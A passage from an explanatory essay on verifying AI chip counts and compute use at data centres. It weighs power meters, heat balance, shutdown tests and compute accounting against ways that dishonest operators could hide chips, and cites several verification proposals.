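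Even a perfect meter misses power from a hidden cable or generator, so Baker and colleagues would compare the readings with the site's cooling, electrical equipment and heat. Heat is the most useful of these because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, whatever its source. In a water-cooled building, the verifier can calculate the heat from the water's flow rate and temperature rise. Removing 127.5 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 3,000 litres a second. If an unmetered generator ran another 10 MW of servers, the water would come out 0.8 °C warmer at the same flow.

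The heat check isn't accurate enough to find a small group of chips. If the measurements of flow and temperature rise each have an error of 2 per cent, the verifier could reliably detect a surplus only if it were at least about 12 MW, or 9,300 H100s with their servers. The check is still useful because it would reveal a large bypass that no electricity meter could detect.

Transformers and cables also limit what a site can draw, but operators install spare capacity, so the limit is loose. Cooling units and backup generators are easier to check because they mostly stand outdoors. Epoch AI already looks for them in satellite images, and a verifier could do the same to notice new ones between visits.

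### Setting a baseline and acting on a surplus

Inspectors who have just counted the chips can measure the site's actual server overhead and PUE instead of relying on data sheets and industry averages. They would ask the operator to run a known job on all the declared chips, then repeat it at several load levels. This would remove much of the systematic error from later comparisons. The error would return whenever the operator changed the hardware or the cooling, so inspectors would need to repeat the measurements regularly, with at least one reading in summer and one in winter.

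A baseline can also conceal undeclared chips if they are running during the calibration, because their power becomes part of the expected draw. For example, 5,000 undeclared H100s in a locked room would add about 7.7 MW, and the verifier would conclude that each declared chip needs 1.61 kW instead of 1.53 kW, which would not look suspicious. The verifier should therefore compare the baseline with measurements of the same server model made elsewhere, and trace where the power goes inside the building.

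Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier could request clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in one place, demand a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose partial penalties. For example, if a site drew 12 MW more in July than expected from its declared chips, the operator might produce logs from a failing chiller. A meter on the IT load would show whether the chiller was to blame, since a cooling fault barely changes that reading. If the IT load was also 12 MW too high, the next step would be a site visit.

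Asking the operator to explain excess power draw before inspecting is fair to an honest operator, but it also warns a dishonest one, who can unplug the undeclared servers the same afternoon. A right to inspect within a day or two would make those servers harder to hide, particularly if cameras at the doors recorded everything that left in the meantime.

Cankaya thinks that the two sides should agree on the whole procedure in advance, and that it should always end with a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. The check won't deter anyone if cheats know that the verifier will accept "a malfunction" as an answer, but the agreement won't last if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Power accounting is especially prone to this problem because a power surplus has many innocent explanations.

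### Switching off the declared chips

Scher and Thiergart discuss a much easier use of meters. An operator who wants to show that a data centre isn't training anything can unplug it, and the verifier can probably confirm that it is unplugged from the site's power draw and knowledge of its on-site generation, or perhaps from thermal images. If only the AI chips are off, power or cooling readings might still be enough, provided that the AI chips' power or cooling needs clearly differ from those of the other equipment.

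The same idea could help find undeclared chips, although this is an inference, not something Scher and Thiergart propose. The operator would switch off every declared chip, and the verifier would measure the remaining power draw. Suppose the example site should then draw 20 MW for switches, pumps and lighting, and the verifier knows this figure with a standard error of 10 per cent, or 2 MW. The smallest detectable surplus would be 6.6 MW, or about 4,300 H100s, compared with 16,500 when the chips ran at full load and the error was 5 per cent. The test can detect a smaller surplus because a percentage error amounts to fewer megawatts when the expected total is small.

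The operator knows when the test is happening and can switch off the undeclared chips at the same moment as the declared ones. The power reading will then fall by more than the declared chips can explain, but the verifier can only notice this by knowing how much power the declared chips were drawing just before, which brings back the problem of load level. A cheating operator could instead switch off the undeclared chips the day before, or run them from batteries to avoid losing computing time. Running 5,000 H100s for an hour takes less than 8 megawatt-hours, so the verifier has to meter or disconnect all storage before the test.

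The test also idles an honest operator's 100,000 chips for an hour, which costs about $200,000 at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Saving and restarting a training run takes additional time. The data centre would have to reduce its load gradually, because a sudden drop of more than 100 MW would worry grid operators.

A shutdown test used to count chips would mostly catch careless operators, because others could turn off their undeclared chips during the test. The test works much better when an agreement orders a pause. Any large remaining power draw would then need an explanation, and an operator who turned chips off to hide them would be complying with the pause.

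### Accounting for computation instead of chips

Baker and colleagues use meters mainly for *compute accounting*, which means checking whether declared jobs explain all the computing a known site has done. They give three ways to do this.

| Option | What the meters supply | How much the declared jobs explain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient use | The hours for which each chip was active | Declared operations ÷ (operations per hour at top speed × the best realistic utilisation) | An honest operator with inefficient code can't explain all its hours |
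| B. Convert energy into operations | The chips' energy use, and from it an estimate of their operations | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated calculations | The conversion depends on the job, clock speed and temperature |
| C. Match patterns | Active hours, and how the draw varies over time | The hours whose pattern fits a job that the verifier has checked | An operator might squeeze a job into fewer hours and keep its pattern |

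Option A requires the least from a meter, which only has to show when a server is working. In a 30-day month, 100,000 H100s supply 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 50 per cent utilisation the run takes 56 million chip-hours. The other 16 million may have gone to a secret job. But if the operator's code reached only 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run took 69 million chip-hours, leaving only about 3 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator make its code more efficient. This would mean handing over some technology, but the operator could pay for the help from its electricity savings.

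In option B, the verifier multiplies the energy the chips used by the number of operations they do per unit of energy. If this comes to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and the declared job needed 10²⁶, the extra 3 × 10²⁵ could be hidden work, or it could be the training program repeating calculations. The verifier could forbid repeated calculations, but this would make training considerably less efficient. Inference programs don't normally repeat calculations, so the option suits them better. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned power-to-compute estimator, which the company intends to test in a demonstrator with 16 H100s.

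The monitors researchers tested in 2026 are early versions of what option C would need. The verifier would run the declared job on similar hardware that it trusts, record the pattern, and look for the same pattern at the site.

A verifier can combine the three options, but not A with B, because those two make conflicting assumptions about training. All three depend on someone having already established which chips are behind each meter, so compute accounting has to follow the chip count and cannot replace it.

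### Whether inspectors need a meter at all

One objection to power accounting is that inspectors who can enter the building and count chips don't need to estimate the number from power draw. In the example above, inspectors would probably find 5,000 undeclared chips by opening racks for five hours. Detecting them with a meter requires a standard error of about 1.5 per cent, which nobody has shown to be achievable at a working site. Inspectors would also find chips that are switched off.

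The usual argument for adding a power meter to inspections is that it keeps working after the inspectors leave, but this helps less than it seems to. If the declared chips average 70 per cent of their maximum draw, the operator can install 30,000 undeclared H100s the day after an inspection and stay below the power ceiling. The fresh baseline from the inspection removes errors in the PUE and the server overhead, but it does not predict how busy the declared chips will be next month.

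Cameras are better at detecting added servers. Scher and Thiergart propose putting cameras inside the halls and jointly monitoring the entrances through which equipment passes, which has a precedent in the START nuclear treaty. They mainly want to stop chips from leaving, but the same cameras would also record 625 new servers arriving, whether or not they were plugged in.

Meter records might still expose an operator who removes undeclared chips before each visit. Removing 5,000 H100s lowers the site's draw by about 7.7 MW. If the site's daily average draw has a standard deviation of 8 MW, nobody would notice one such dip. But over ten visits, the average dip would have a standard error of 2.5 MW, so an average fall of 7.7 MW would stand out. The operator could hide the dips by running the declared chips harder on those days, if it anticipated the problem and those chips were not already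 at full load.

Power meters are useful mainly because inspectors are scarce. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres may have to register if they use more than 1 MW, roughly the draw of 1,000 H100s. Thousands or tens of thousands of sites would qualify, too many to search every few months. A trustworthy reading of all the power entering a 3 MW site shows that it isn't running more than about 2,000 H100s at full power, whatever else it contains. The verifier could then leave many small sites alone and send inspectors to the larger ones, starting with those whose readings are hardest to explain. This doesn't require a meter accurate to 1 per cent.

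That filter is weaker if a cheater can spread chips over many sites. Harack and colleagues assume that training across separate data centres will soon be almost as efficient as training in one, so they think a verifier has to cover small data centres too. Fifty sites with 2,000 undeclared H100s each would together hold as many chips as the whole example site.

### Secrets and cost

A rival could use power readings taken every second to tell when a site's training runs start and stop. Power accounting doesn't need such frequent readings, so the operator could insist on a meter that records only hourly averages.

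The operator will also worry that the verifier's meters might do more than measure power. Baker and colleagues borrow two safeguards from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on site while the operator watches, and the operator could open a random sample of the meters to look for unauthorised functions. But if the logs stay on site, the verifier won't learn of a surplus until the next visit, which gives up much of the advantage of continuous metering. Sending out one total a day over a link that both sides can monitor might be an acceptable compromise.

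Inspections reveal much more than power metering does, because inspectors counting chips also see how the operator has arranged its racks, network and cooling. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who review code, a more sensitive task, live on site and have limited contact with their own country. A state might ask for the same at a military data centre, where even the total power draw may be secret because it indicates how much computing the armed forces have. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools will let states and companies show compliance without exposing their secrets.

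The meters should be cheap compared with the chips. If a rack meter costs $1,000 to buy and install, metering the example site's 3,125 racks costs about $3 million, or 0.1 per cent of the $3 billion its chips would cost at $30,000 each. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system that costs less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware it monitors. The meter and chip prices are assumptions, but the meters would have to cost ten times as much to reach 1 per cent. Inspectors' salaries, guards and interrupted work would probably cost more over the years than the meters.

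### How much weight different authors give to metering

Most authors give power metering a minor role. In their summary of how to locate AI chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend intelligence work, physical inspections, continuous monitoring such as cameras, secure mechanisms on the chips and control of the supply chain. They discuss power accounting only in the appendix. They think inspectors with enough access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

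Baker and colleagues value meters more, but for checking what chips do rather than how many there are. They place power readings in one of six verification layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on its own. They expect that states could evade this layer until researchers solve several technical problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need much less preparation.

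According to Harack and colleagues, a state can observe a rival's investment in power infrastructure without permission and learn the broad outline of what the rival is doing. To verify compliance with detailed rules, they would rely on special verification hardware inside data centres and a jointly checked facility that can examine sensitive data in private. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues more generally that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much physical equipment.

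More recent designs focus on data cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that carries data between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would produce a digital fingerprint of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind it. Cankaya's own design for checking declared jobs also uses taps, and leaves chip tracking to others.

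Plan A, a proposal from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends these rules against the complaint that only a world dictatorship could enforce them. The technical side of the 2026 debate over Plan A has been about how to make sure that monitored chips answer users and don't train new models. The main methods discussed are limiting the data that passes between racks, wiping memory, re-running samples of the chips' work and using cryptographic proofs, none of which counts chips.

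However, Plan A depends on a good count. Its most optimistic estimate is that governments could keep the unmonitored share of the world's computing power to 0.1 per cent. Power accounting could not confirm a figure that low. Even with a 1 per cent standard error, it could reliably detect extra chips at the example site only if they amounted to at least 3.3 per cent of those declared, which is 33 times the 0.1 per cent figure.

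Some proposed research could show whether meters should have a larger role. IFP, a US think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and shared hardware testbeds, and having intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing without the other side's cooperation. A testbed with a few thousand chips would be large enough for a blind trial, in which the operator secretly adds servers and the verifier tries to detect them from the meter readings alone.
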